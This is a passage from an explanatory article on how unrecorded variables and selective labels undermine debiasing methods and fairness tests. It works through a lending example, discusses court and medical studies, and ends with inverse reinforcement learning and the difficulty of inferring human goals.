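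The extrapolation allows judges to rank defendants differently, but the chosen curve must describe how misconduct changes as judges become more lenient. In World 1, the default rate in group A is 10% for an officer who approves 60% of applicants and 15% for one who approves 80%. A straight line through these points predicts 20% for an officer who approves everyone, but the true figure is 18%. In World 2, every officer has a default rate of 10%, so the line is flat. If the bank in World 1 also had an officer who approved 90%, with a default rate of 16.7%, a line through the two most lenient officers would predict 18.3%. The extrapolation would distinguish the two worlds with or without this officer, but it is more precise when some officers approve nearly everyone.

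Arnold and colleagues tested their curves on predicted misconduct, which they could also calculate for detained defendants. The extrapolations came close to the known averages, although the 95% interval for white defendants narrowly missed the known value. The researchers also calculated bounds that needed no curve. The disparity was between 2 and 9 points based on a release rate of 80%, and between 4 and 7 points based on a release rate of 90%. With white defendants' risk at 34.6%, Black defendants' risk would have to be 51.6% for the disparity to be zero, a gap nearly twice the estimated one.

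This is strong evidence, but it depends on how closely the court's rota approximates random assignment. Statistical tests did not reject random assignment, though the result for Black defendants was fairly close to the usual threshold (*p* = 0.101). The release rates are adjusted for court and time, so a judge plotted above 90% may have released a smaller share of defendants than the plot shows.

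The result concerns disparate impact, not differential treatment as defined for the lending example. In World 2, the measured gap between applicants who would behave the same way is 20 points. In World 1, it is 18.8 points, although the officer applies one rule to everybody, because the sign predicts repayment imperfectly and people in group B who would repay are less likely to have it. An auditor could therefore distinguish the two worlds using the estimated risks, but the disparate impact would barely help. Arnold and colleagues needed a more detailed model of judges' preferences and skill to separate the causes, and found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges rely on real differences between groups.

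Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, extended the approach from auditing judges to building models. By their definition, an algorithm discriminates when its inputs differ systematically between groups among people with the same true outcome. For example, if people in group B who would repay have shorter credit histories than people in group A who would repay, a score based on credit history will underrate those in group B. With random assignment, the method can estimate these differences for the whole population, including people without recorded outcomes, and remove them from the inputs. On the New York data, the resulting algorithms eliminated this kind of discrimination and also predicted more accurately, because the method corrects for selective labels. The correction depends on the assumptions behind the extrapolation, and it equalises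 treatment among people with the same outcome, which is one defensible meaning of fairness among others.

### Filling in outcomes from expert agreement

Without random assignment, an analyst might still be able to use cases on which decision-makers agree. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. If every officer would refuse applicants with a certain kind of file, the analyst records those applicants as defaults and trains the model on both the observed and the filled-in outcomes. The model can then learn what the experts seem to know about cases whose outcomes are never observed.

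In the lending example, this method would fill in nothing, because the officer approves 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and the records contain nothing else that distinguishes the applicants. The method therefore doesn't rule out either world.

Recording a default wherever every officer refused is harmful when the officers share a bias. Suppose the file also showed each applicant's district, and every officer in World 2 refused the same 200 people from group B because of a prejudice against where they lived. The analyst would record 200 defaults for them, although only 20 would have defaulted. Even with a correct 10% risk for the other 800, the group's estimated risk would be 28% instead of 10%, and the model would reproduce the officers' prejudice as a higher predicted risk of default. The 2018 paper limits training on the filled-in data to cases where analysts believe that the agreement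 comes from expertise. Where it is unclear whether agreed decisions are correct, the paper suggests using the data only for evaluation.

Another approach is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where a treatment decision can make it impossible to observe whether a patient would have recovered. The researchers evaluate models with standard measures on cases whose outcomes are certain, and use clinicians' guesses for the others. Separating the two sets shows how much of a model's apparent accuracy depends on opinion. But if clinicians were too pessimistic about certain patients when they treated them, their guesses may repeat that mistake.

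### Approving some rejected applicants at random

The most direct way to learn about refused applicants is to lend to some of them. Suppose the bank picks 100 of the 400 refused applicants in group A at random and approves them. About 30 will default in World 1 and about 10 in World 2. Chance alone rarely produces a difference that large, so this experiment would rule out the false world. The bank doesn't have to assume anything about how officers rank applicants, and it can repeat the experiment for group B.

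The new outcomes would also reveal the stricter standard applied to group A by the officer described earlier who approves only three quarters of its members with the sign. Refused applicants would default 20% of the time in group A and 30% in group B, because half of those refused in group A have the sign.

If each default costs the bank $4,000 and each repaid loan earns $600, the 100 experimental loans would lose about $78,000 in World 1 and earn about $14,000 in World 2. Borrowers could be harmed too, since those who default may damage their credit records and end up worse off than if the bank had refused them. The bank could reduce the harm by making small loans or giving borderline applicants a higher chance of approval. If it records each person's chance of selection, it can reweight the results to represent everyone it refused.

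*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies how long a decision-maker should keep accepting cases to learn from their outcomes. Its simplified setting has selective labels but leaves out individual characteristics. If later rewards count for less, the best policy is to accept until the evidence becomes bad enough, then stop. A bank that follows this policy could stop lending after a run of bad luck and never discover its mistake. If only the long-run average reward matters, the best policy always keeps some chance of accepting, so learning never ends.

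Random selection is much harder to justify in other settings. A court that released high-risk defendants at random would expose other people to harm without their consent, and detaining low-risk defendants at random would be even worse. A hospital could offer a cheap blood test to a random sample of patients doctors did not plan to test, but not an invasive heart examination.

### Recording reasons at decision time

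A bank can also ask officers to record their reasons before each decision. If an officer notes that an applicant has a signed contract and attaches a copy, the contract enters the data. In World 1, this would let the auditor rule out World 2.

Written reasons are weaker evidence in World 2. An officer who favours group A can describe its applicants as promising, so the file would look like World 1 unless somebody checks the descriptions. The checks must also cover refused applicants, because an officer might not ask people in group B whether they have a contract. Asking about specific facts is therefore better than leaving a blank box for comments.

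Filling in the new field takes time on every application, and applicants give up some privacy. Officers may also change how they decide once they know someone will read their reasons. That might improve their decisions, but it would make the new records a poor guide to the old ones. The bank also cannot recover the reasons behind earlier decisions.

### Using a trial to measure confounding

Researchers can also use the results of a randomised trial to set a lower limit on the strength of the confounding in a larger set of ordinary records. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) develops this idea for medicine, where researchers often have both a trial of a treatment and records of patients whose doctors chose it. The analyst runs a sensitivity analysis on the records, and the lower limit is the smallest cap on the strength of U that makes them compatible with the trial's result.

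The bank's 100 experimental loans could serve the same purpose. If 30 of them defaulted, matching the 30% default risk of refused applicants in World 1, the marginal sensitivity model would need a cap of at least 3. But because of sampling error, 30 defaults out of 100 are also compatible with a true rate as low as about 21%, so the bank could be confident only that the strength is at least about 2.1. That would still rule out World 2, where the strength is 1.

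A difference between the trial and the records can reveal confounding, but agreement does not prove that there was none, because unrecorded influences can cancel out on average. For example, an officer might refuse the riskiest people in one trade and the safest in another. The method raises few ethical concerns when a suitable trial already exists, but otherwise someone has to run one.

A disagreement can also have other causes, such as differences between the people in the trial and those in the records. If a bank ran its experiment only at city branches, a higher default rate among the experimental borrowers might reflect who uses those branches rather than what its officers had noticed about applicants elsewhere. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) tries to distinguish hidden confounding from participant selection by relating the size of the bias to how well models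 predict from the recorded variables.

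## What debiasing procedures and fairness tests assume about the unrecorded variable

Many developers have no trial, random assignment of cases or budget for experimental loans, so they debias a model using only the records they already have. No procedure limited to those records can produce the right model in both worlds of the lending example. Each procedure is therefore correct only under some assumption about the unrecorded variable (U), whether or not its users state that assumption.

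### Equal approval rates in the lending example

With an equal-rate constraint, the developer looks for the most accurate model that keeps a chosen rate the same in both groups. Demographic parity, the simplest version, equalises approval rates. Suppose the bank replaces its officer with a model that also makes 1,000 loans but approves 500 people from each group. The file contains nothing that distinguishes applicants within a group, so the model picks among them at random.

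In World 2, where the officer favours group A, this is the right correction. It removes the favouritism, and 10% of borrowers still default. In World 1, the officer favours neither group and acts on a good sign missing from the file. After the correction, the model's borrowers default at their group's average rate, 18% in A and 22% in B. That makes 90 + 110 = 200 defaults, or 20% of borrowers, twice the officer's rate. The model also refuses half the people who have the sign.

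| How the bank makes 1,000 loans | Approved in A and B | Defaults in World 1 | Defaults in World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer decides | 600 and 400 | 100 | 100 |
| A model copies the officer's approval rates | 600 and 400 | 196 | 100 |
| A model approves equal shares | 500 and 500 | 200 | 100 |
| A model approves equal shares and can see the sign | 500 and 500 | 120 | 100 |

Almost all the extra defaults in World 1 come from losing the officer's information rather than from the constraint. A model that copied the officer's unequal rates would have 196 defaults, and equalising the rates adds only four. If the bank recorded the sign, the model could give all 500 of group A's loans to people who have it. In group B it could approve the 400 who have it and 100 who don't. The two groups would then have 120 defaults in total.

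Using demographic parity to correct for past bias assumes that an unbiased officer would have approved both groups equally often. For that to hold, the legitimate reasons missing from the file must be equally common in both groups among people with the same recorded characteristics.

### Removing the group and its traces

The oldest remedy is to delete the group column before training. In the lending example, a model trained without it would approve half of all applicants, with the same results as requiring equal approval rates. Real files contain more features than the example does, and *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) notes that this remedy is largely ineffective because other features encode the group.

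In the earlier two-neighbourhood example, a model that uses only the neighbourhood cuts the gap between the groups from 20 points to 7 if the officer responds to group, but leaves it at 20 if the officer responds to neighbourhood. Dropping the group column removes the bias completely only if the bias acted through the group itself and nothing else in the file is a proxy for it.

Adversarial removal is meant to remove the stand-ins as well. The developer trains two models together. The lending model converts each application into a set of numbers and uses them to make the decision, while the adversary predicts the applicant's group from the same numbers. Training penalises the lending model whenever the adversary predicts accurately. If the process succeeds, the numbers contain no information about group. This is the right goal if every recorded difference between the groups is either irrelevant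 or a product of bias.

In World 1, the officer's notes are positive for 1,000 of the 2,000 applicants, and most of those people have the sign. A model trained on the officer's decisions learns to associate positive notes with approval. If it approves those 1,000 people, 140 default. But positive notes are more common in group A, so the adversary can use them to predict an applicant's group. A lending model that doesn't receive the group as an input can prevent this completely only by ignoring the notes, which returns it to random selection and 200 defaults.

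If the officer in World 2 writes each note to fit a decision already made, the notes contain only favouritism and removing them is right, but the records are the same in both cases.

### Correcting the labels

Jiang and Nachum assume that unbiased labels exist, that someone who meant to be accurate but was biased overwrote them, and that the developer can correct for this by reweighting the training examples. If the goal is demographic parity, the developer trains a model and compares each group's approval rate with the overall rate. If a group's rate is below the overall rate, the developer gives more weight to its approvals and less to its refusals, and does the reverse if the rate is above it. The developer then retrains the model and repeats the process until the rates are equal.

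In the lending example, with the officer's decision as the label, approvals in group A get a weight of 0.4 and refusals get 0.6. The 600 approvals and 400 refusals then count as 240 each. In group B, the weights are reversed, and approvals and refusals again count as 240 each. A model trained on the weighted records gives everyone a 50% chance of approval.

The justification is a formula for the unbiased labels:

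P(unbiased label = *y* | *x*) ∝ P(recorded label = *y* | *x*) × exp(Σ λₖ*c*ₖ(*x*, *y*))

Here *c*ₖ measures how much a label contributes to violating the *k*th fairness constraint, and λₖ is a coefficient that the procedure finds by trial. The formula assumes that the unbiased labels satisfy the chosen constraint exactly, and that the recorded labels are the closest ones to them that contain a given amount of bias. Jiang and Nachum measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another. Under demographic parity, the second assumption implies that the bias multiplied the odds of approval by the same factor for everyone in a group. An officer who was harsh only towards young members of group B would violate that assumption.

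If both assumptions hold, along with some technical conditions, the model approaches the unbiased labels as the data grow. In World 1, the officer's decisions were already unbiased at 60% and 40%, so the procedure replaces correct labels with wrong ones, and more data would bring the model closer to the wrong labels.

The clearest test of the method used images of handwritten digits. Jiang and Nachum changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2", then required the model to predict "2" for 10% of images, the rate in the true labels. Accuracy was 96.2%, compared with 88.2% without the correction and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. Jiang and Nachum knew the true rate, but a bank doesn't know what share of applicants an unbiased officer would have approved.

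They also tested the method on five real datasets, where it often came closest to satisfying the chosen constraint. One was the COMPAS data, which record whether defendants in a Florida county were arrested again within two years. There the method cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.205 to 0.016, while the error rate rose from 31.5% to 35.4%. But the method is based on the assumption that the recorded labels are biased, and the error rate is measured against those labels, so it can't show whether the predictions moved closer to the correct ones.

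### Filling in labels for people nobody selected

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* deals with medical records in which an untested patient counts as healthy. If doctors test women less often than men with the same symptoms, a model trained on these records will underestimate women's risk. The paper proposes an expectation-maximization algorithm, which alternates between guessing the missing labels and retraining the model on the guesses.

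The algorithm first trains a model on tested patients and estimates every patient's chance of being tested from their group and other characteristics. In the expectation step, it gives each untested patient the model's current estimate of their risk as a provisional label. In the maximization step, it trains the model on the recorded and provisional labels together, with a penalty that lowers the estimates for untested patients who had a high chance of being tested. When that chance is near zero, the penalty disappears and the provisional label doesn't change, so the algorithm learns nothing about the kinds of patients doctors never test.

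The method's causal diagram has no U. It assumes the recorded characteristics are enough to predict the illness, and that group affects only who gets tested. A doctor who orders a test because of a symptom missing from the file violates this assumption, as in the ECG study that found reversed rankings among untested patients. In the lending example, the algorithm would start by giving every refused applicant a 10% risk of default. It could not then use the records to reach 30% in World 1 and 10% in World 2.

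The researchers evaluated the method on synthetic data and on predicting sepsis from real clinical records under various simulated testing policies. It reduced differences in performance between groups, and the model was no less accurate than the alternatives. The synthetic data followed the diagram the method assumes, so those experiments could not show how well the method works when doctors know more than the record contains.

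### When the form of the bias is known

When a strong assumption about bias is true, a fairness constraint can improve accuracy as well as equalise a statistic. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain conditions, a constraint makes a model trained on biased data as accurate as possible on the real population.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, the best possible model would approve 500 people, of whom 400 are good candidates, and refuse 500, of whom 100 are good. Suppose also that four fifths of the good candidates in group B are missing from the training data. Among the people in group B whom the best model would approve, 80 good candidates and 100 bad ones remain. A model trained without constraints will make fewer errors on these records by refusing everyone in group B.

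Equal opportunity, a constraint that requires equal true positive rates, prevents this. The best model still satisfies it on the biased data, because it approves 80 of the remaining 100 good candidates in group B and 400 of 500 in group A. A model that refused everyone in group B would have to refuse all the good candidates in group A too, which would cause many errors. Let *r* be group B's share of the population, η the best model's error rate and β the share of group B's good candidates who remain in the data. Training with the constraint recovers the best model if:

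(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*((1 − η)β − η) > 0

In the example, *r* is 0.5 and both η and β are 0.2, so the left side is 0.28. A longer version of the condition covers data in which some good candidates also have the wrong label. If group B makes up at most a third of the population and the best model is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people, recovery succeeds however strong the bias is, as long as the data still include some correctly labeled good candidates.

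The choice of fairness constraint matters because some constraints rule out the best model. In the example, the best model approves 50% of group A but only 180 of the 600 people left in group B, or 30%, so it violates demographic parity measured on the biased data. When labels are wrong but nobody is missing, the best model satisfies demographic parity, because wrong labels do not change how many people are in each group and the model still approves equal shares of both. Blum and Stangl nonetheless consider demographic parity inadequate in this case too. Equalized odds fails with wrong labels, because good candidates labelled as bad count as false positives when the model approves them.

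Reweighting group B to match group A's share of good candidates works if people are missing or labels are wrong, but it can fail when both happen. Suppose group B has 200 good candidates and 600 bad ones, two thirds of the bad ones are missing, and half of the good ones have the wrong label. Then 100 of the 400 people in the records are labeled good, which is 25%, the same share as in the full population, so reweighting changes nothing despite the wrong labels. Blum and Stangl warn that the form of such a correction depends on the exact model of the bias.

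Their theorem requires that group A's data are unbiased, that the two groups contain equal shares of good candidates, and that the bias affects good candidates regardless of their recorded features. They cite offences that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. In the lending example, 90% of applicants in each group would repay in World 2, but 82% and 78% would in World 1. The theorem therefore does not cover World 1, and the bank cannot tell which world it is in.

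*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any data distribution and any class of models, provided that the best model is fair and robust and the bias meets certain simple conditions. Anyone applying this result still has to know that the best model is fair.

### Equal rates as a policy

A bank can also choose equal approval rates without claiming that its officers were biased. It may believe that group B has fewer signed contracts because other firms excluded its members in the past, and decide not to pass that disadvantage on. The bank can check from its own records whether it has met this goal. The choice is not mistaken just because World 1 is true.

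The number of defaults still depends on U. The same policy leads to 100 defaults in World 2 and 200 in World 1, so the bank cannot know in advance how many to expect. But because the model picks applicants at random within each group, its borrowers are a representative sample, and their default rates would soon show which world the bank is in. The policy therefore also serves as the kind of experiment described in the previous section. Calling the resulting model "debiased" would add a claim about the past that the policy doesn't depend on.

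### How unrecorded information affects fairness tests

In the lending example, a model trained on approved borrowers predicts a 10% risk of default for everyone. If the developer also tests it on approved borrowers, it looks perfectly calibrated and has the same error rates in both groups, whichever world is true. If the bank then lent to everyone with a predicted risk below 15%, it would approve all 2,000 applicants and expect 200 defaults, but in World 1 there would be 400.

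Labels can also be wrong for people whose outcomes are on record. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, examined scores that courts use to predict reoffending. The data contain only rearrests, and police may be more likely to arrest people of one race for the same offence. The researchers call people who reoffended but were not rearrested "hidden recidivists". To keep the analysis simple, they assume that all hidden recidivists are white and that nobody was arrested wrongly. Their sensitivity parameter, α, is the share of white defendants who are hidden recidivists.

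The first reanalysis was of the COMPAS risk score. In 2016, ProPublica reported that the score had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white ones. Critics replied that the score was calibrated, and a popular explanation was that the unequal error rates only reflected a higher rearrest rate among Black defendants. If α were 12%, both groups would have reoffended at the same rate, but most ways of distributing the hidden recidivists across the scores would make the racial disparities larger.

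Among white defendants, the recorded false negative rate was 48% and the recorded false positive rate was 23%. Counting the hidden recidivists would lower the false negative rate only if more than 52% of them had high scores, and would raise the false positive rate only if fewer than 23% did. These conditions can't both hold, so hidden reoffending among white defendants must widen at least one of the two error-rate gaps.

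The evidence for calibration was also fragile. The score easily passed a standard statistical test (*p* = 0.49), but it would fail if there were 20 hidden recidivists who all scored 8 out of 10. When Fogliato and colleagues assumed that no more than about a tenth of the recidivists at any score were hidden, 30 were enough to make it fail.

Their second dataset came from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission. A score they built from it appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders, so a developer might want to lower those offenders' scores. But if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped rearrest, the score would be calibrated for actual reoffending, and lowering it for white offenders would introduce a bias and increase the disparity between the groups.

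Fairness constraints can still be useful when labels are flawed. Fogliato and colleagues compared four COMPAS classifiers that each labelled about 30% of defendants high risk. For the two without fairness constraints, no pattern of hidden reoffending with α up to 20% could make the true error rates equal. For the two trained towards equal opportunity, equality became possible once α exceeded 8%. The constrained classifiers could therefore be fair with respect to reoffending, but this result does not establish that they are.

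### The Fragility of Fairness

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, generalise this analysis to many metrics and three kinds of bias in the data. Proxy label bias arises when the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters, as when a firm predicts performance reviews because it cannot measure the quality of employees. Selection bias covers selective labels and other cases in which the data omit part of the relevant population. The third kind comes from extra-classificatory policies, which are other decisions by the organisation that change the outcome. If a bank charges one group higher interest, more of its members may default, and the bank's records will then seem to justify refusing them loans.

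Their method needs only each person's group, outcome and prediction. It has three main steps:

1. The analyst draws a causal diagram of how the bias arises.
2. The analyst caps its strength, for example by assuming that at most 5% of labels are wrong.
3. A solver searches all the causal models that fit the records, the diagram and the cap for the highest and lowest values of the fairness metric.

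The search is possible because every variable has only a few values, so one variable can depend on the others in only finitely many ways. A causal model then reduces to a list of probabilities, one for each pattern of dependence, and the metric becomes a ratio of polynomials in those probabilities. The solver uses branch and bound, which repeatedly divides the space of possibilities and discards parts that cannot contain the extreme value. If it stops early, the bounds are wider than necessary but still valid.

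As a check, Fawkes and colleagues recomputed the COMPAS bounds on error rates, and their results matched the earlier formulas. They then added the assumption that an offender's chance of escaping arrest does not depend on the characteristics behind the risk score. Under this assumption, the offenders police caught are a representative sample of all offenders in their group, so the false negative rate is known exactly. They warn that an unrealistic assumption of this kind gives a false sense of security, and advise analysts to begin with as few assumptions as possible.

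They also looked for the three biases in standard benchmark datasets. In the main text they count 14 datasets connected with a real decision, but in the appendix they list 12, plus three whose tasks they treat as synthetic. Each of the 12 had at least one of the biases, and eight had all three.

The main experiment used 18 classifiers on each of 14 datasets, one for each combination of three model types and six fairness constraints. Even small amounts of bias often made the original fairness result uninformative. In one test, a classifier was trained to satisfy equalized odds on the Adult dataset of census income records. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, the upper bound on the difference in error rates reached its largest possible value. This is a worst case on a single dataset and does not show that such small flaws usually have so large an effect.

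Errors in 5% of labels can matter so much partly because some groups are small. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 people includes only 40 members of group B with a recorded positive outcome, and the model approves all 40. The group's true positive rate appears to be 100%. If 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, all 40 could really be negatives, while 10 members of group B whom the model refused could be positives. The group's actual true positive rate would then be zero.

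Demographic parity was less fragile because approval rates do not depend on outcomes, so wrong labels cannot affect them. Missing people can change these rates, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the records cover 950 people out of 1,000 and the model approves 100 of the 200 from group B. Even if all 50 missing people belong to group B, its approval rate must be between 100/250 = 40% and 150/250 = 60%. Predictive parity was the most fragile metric on average, although the order varied between datasets. Equalized odds was more fragile than either error rate alone because it takes the larger of the two error-rate differences.

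An auditor can therefore be more confident about demographic parity than about the other metrics, but this does not make it better evidence of unbiased decisions. In the lending example, the auditor knows the exact gap in approval rates, 20 points, but can't tell how much of it comes from differential treatment. The other metrics are much less certain in this example than in the Adult test, because outcomes are missing for half of the applicants rather than 5%.

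### Causal definitions of fairness

Some researchers define a model as counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, allowing for everything that group membership would have changed about them. This definition can distinguish situations in which the metrics above give identical results, but applying it requires a causal model.

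Suppose the officer in World 1 refuses an applicant from group B for lack of a signed contract. If customers' prejudice makes it harder for group B to win contracts, the same applicant might have had a contract, and therefore the loan, as a member of group A. The refusal is then counterfactually unfair, even though the officer applied the same rule to everyone. If group B's members instead just happen to live in a region with few large customers, changing the applicant's group would not change the region, the missing contract or the refusal. If nobody recorded the region, we can't tell from the records which explanation is right.

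Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, using data on American law students. The aim was to predict first-year grades from earlier grades and an admission test, fairly with respect to race. The standard method estimates how race affects earlier grades, and how race and earlier grades affect the test score. It then makes predictions using only the part of each student's results that these influences do not explain.

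The method assumes that nothing unrecorded links the leftover parts. If something does, such as a family's ability to pay for tutoring, those parts may still be influenced by race. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore set a maximum correlation between those parts and calculated how much the prediction for a student could change if the student's race were different. They did the same with a staff survey from Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from three measures of job satisfaction.

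In both datasets, the measured unfairness generally grew with the correlation but stayed below that of two ordinary models, one using every variable and the other using all but race. However, Kilbertus and colleagues measured the ordinary models' unfairness by how far their predictions were from those of the counterfactually fair model, so the comparison treats that model as the standard and can't independently show that it is fairer. The analysis also covers only links between the recorded features, not a variable related to both group and a feature, like the region in the lending example. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) proposes a sensitivity framework based on neural networks for causal definitions of fairness.

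Other causal tests compare averages. Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, matched each woman in the Adult data with similar men and estimated that women's odds of earning more than $50,000 were 0.56 times those of men. The method assumes no unrecorded confounding, but the result remained significant up to a value of 4.5 for the parameter in Rosenbaum's model. They found no significant difference in arrests between matched Black-Hispanic and white men in data on police stops in New York in 2014, and called this result robust too. But Rosenbaum's parameter is hard to interpret when there was no significant difference for U to remove, and a weaker U might be enough to hide a real difference.

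Ruling out confounding would still not show how many people's decisions depend on their group. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) treats counterfactual fairness as a quantity to bound. In the lending example, suppose an auditor knew that 60% of applicants would be approved if all were in group A, and 40% if all were in group B. The share whose decision depends on their group could still be anywhere from 20% to 100%. It would be 20% if nobody would do better in group B, and 100% if the officer would approve 60% of applicants only as members of A and the other 40% only as members of B.

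## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

Loan officers can treat groups differently, and they can also make systematic errors of judgement. To remove these errors from a model trained on their decisions, a developer has to work out what the officers were trying to achieve, then build a model that achieves it better.

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a person's goals from their behaviour. They represent those goals as a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number, and look for the function that best explains the person's choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published real-world use. Researchers inferred how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million Google Maps trips, and used this to improve recommended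 routes by 16–24%.

Most of these methods assume that people choose rationally apart from random noise. If a loan officer mistakenly underrates self-employed applicants, such a method will treat the mistake as a dislike of lending to them.

### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about someone who may be irrational in unknown ways. They assume the observer already knows the person's policy (π), or what the person would do in every possible situation. The person's planner (p) turns their goals, represented by a reward function (R), into this policy. The planner includes every bias and mistake. A planner and a reward function fit the behaviour if p(R) = π.

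Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy.

Suppose a loan officer approves every salaried applicant and refuses every self-employed one. The officer wants to make a profit. A loan is worth 0.5 if the applicant is salaried and 0.4 if self-employed, and a refusal is worth 0. But the officer underrates loans to self-employed applicants by 0.6, so those loans seem to be worth -0.2. The first row of the table gives this true explanation, and the other rows fit the officer's decisions equally well.

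| What the officer wants | How the officer chooses | Whom a model with that goal would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Takes the action that looks best, but underrates loans to the self-employed by 0.6 | Everyone |
| Nothing (every action is worth 0) | Approves the salaried and refuses the self-employed regardless of goals | No preference |
| To act exactly as they do (1 for each action they take, 0 for the alternative) | Takes the best action | Salaried applicants only |
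| To do the opposite (−1 for each action they take, 0 for the alternative) | Takes the worst action | Self-employed applicants only |
| Losses (−0.5 and −0.4 for the two kinds of loan) | Takes the action that looks worst, but overrates loans to the self-employed by 0.6 | Nobody |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle explanations degenerate. In one of them, the officer is perfectly anti-rational and has the opposite goals of a perfectly rational officer who behaves the same way. The last row reverses both the goal and the planner of the true explanation. An auditor who wants to know whether the officer misjudges self-employed applicants or doesn't want to lend to them has to choose between the first and third rows, and the officer's decisions support both equally.

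A model that acts on the wrong explanation can do serious harm. Its regret is the reward it loses by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that for any policy the model follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose either approving or refusing is worth 1 and the other is worth −1, but the model doesn't know which. Choosing either action risks a regret of 2, the maximum. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 whichever action is better, and no policy can guarantee less.

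### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

An officer who tries to lose money and fails sounds contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations in favour of simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They argue as follows:

1. Applying a planner to a reward function produces the policy and takes little extra code. No explanation that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
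2. A short program can turn the policy into any of the three degenerate explanations, so these are among the simplest that fit.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes little code, so the true explanation and its reverse are about equally simple.
4. A reasonable explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail.

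The regret result and the theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour hold regardless of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the second and third steps only for languages in which converting between explanations adds at most *c* to a program's length, where *c* is small enough to seem reasonable. "Among the simplest" then means within *c* of the minimum. Ordinary programming languages probably meet this condition, since finding the best action takes little more than a loop and a comparison. But someone could design a language in which the program "0" produces the true explanation, which would then be the simplest. Changing the language alters complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and how to define a reasonable language is an open problem.

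The fourth step is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's behaviour would have to specify how strong this bias is for each product and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating goals from mistakes. These difficulties make the conjecture plausible. Even if it is false, the third step means that simplicity gives no reason to prefer the true goals to their opposites.

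Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, according to a proof sketch in the paper's appendix. For two of the three degenerate explanations, the sketch works only if we also assume that the planner can read the reward function's code.

### Why seeing more situations may not help

Researchers already knew of two other, less serious ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, does not change which actions are best, so it makes no practical difference. The second arises when an observer has seen too few situations. If a rational officer approves a loan at 15% interest, the observer learns only that the officer prefers this loan to a refusal. The observer can find out how much the officer values the loan by varying the interest rate until the officer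 starts refusing. Armstrong and Mindermann credit Amin and Singh (2016) with distinguishing the two ambiguities, and note that observing optimal behaviour in a wide enough class of environments resolves the second.

Observing a person in more situations may not help when the planner, the process that turns their goals into decisions, is unknown. A loan officer who wants profit makes the same decision at every interest rate as one who wants losses but whose planner reverses that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations would add nothing.

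Repayment data would not show what the officer wanted either. If the bank lent to a random sample of self-employed applicants and they repaid, it would learn that refusing such applicants cost money, but not whether the officer had been trying to make money.

### Assumptions about what people want

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation. For example, most people would assume that an officer who makes bad loans did not intend to lose the bank's money.

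Knowing how someone reached a decision might also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and think, based on the cards, that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is stronger. If Alice were a computer program, researchers could read her code to find out how she made the decision. To learn this from a human brain, they would first have to work out what its internal signals mean.

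Another option is to assume that people are close to rational. This rules out the officer who always takes the worst action, but it has to allow for real mistakes. An observer who assumes that the officer is perfectly rational has to interpret the officer's refusals of self-employed applicants as a wish not to lend to them.

A bias that the observer understands can even reveal goals that rational behaviour would hide. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole, with rewards in two directions. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, while an optimist heads for the larger one despite the risk.

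### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data. In one version, the observer is given the person's goals in some tasks, uses those tasks to learn how the person plans, then infers their goals in other tasks. In a second version, the observer is given no goals but assumes the person is close to rational, so training starts with a planner that imitates a rational agent and then adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour. Both versions assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks.

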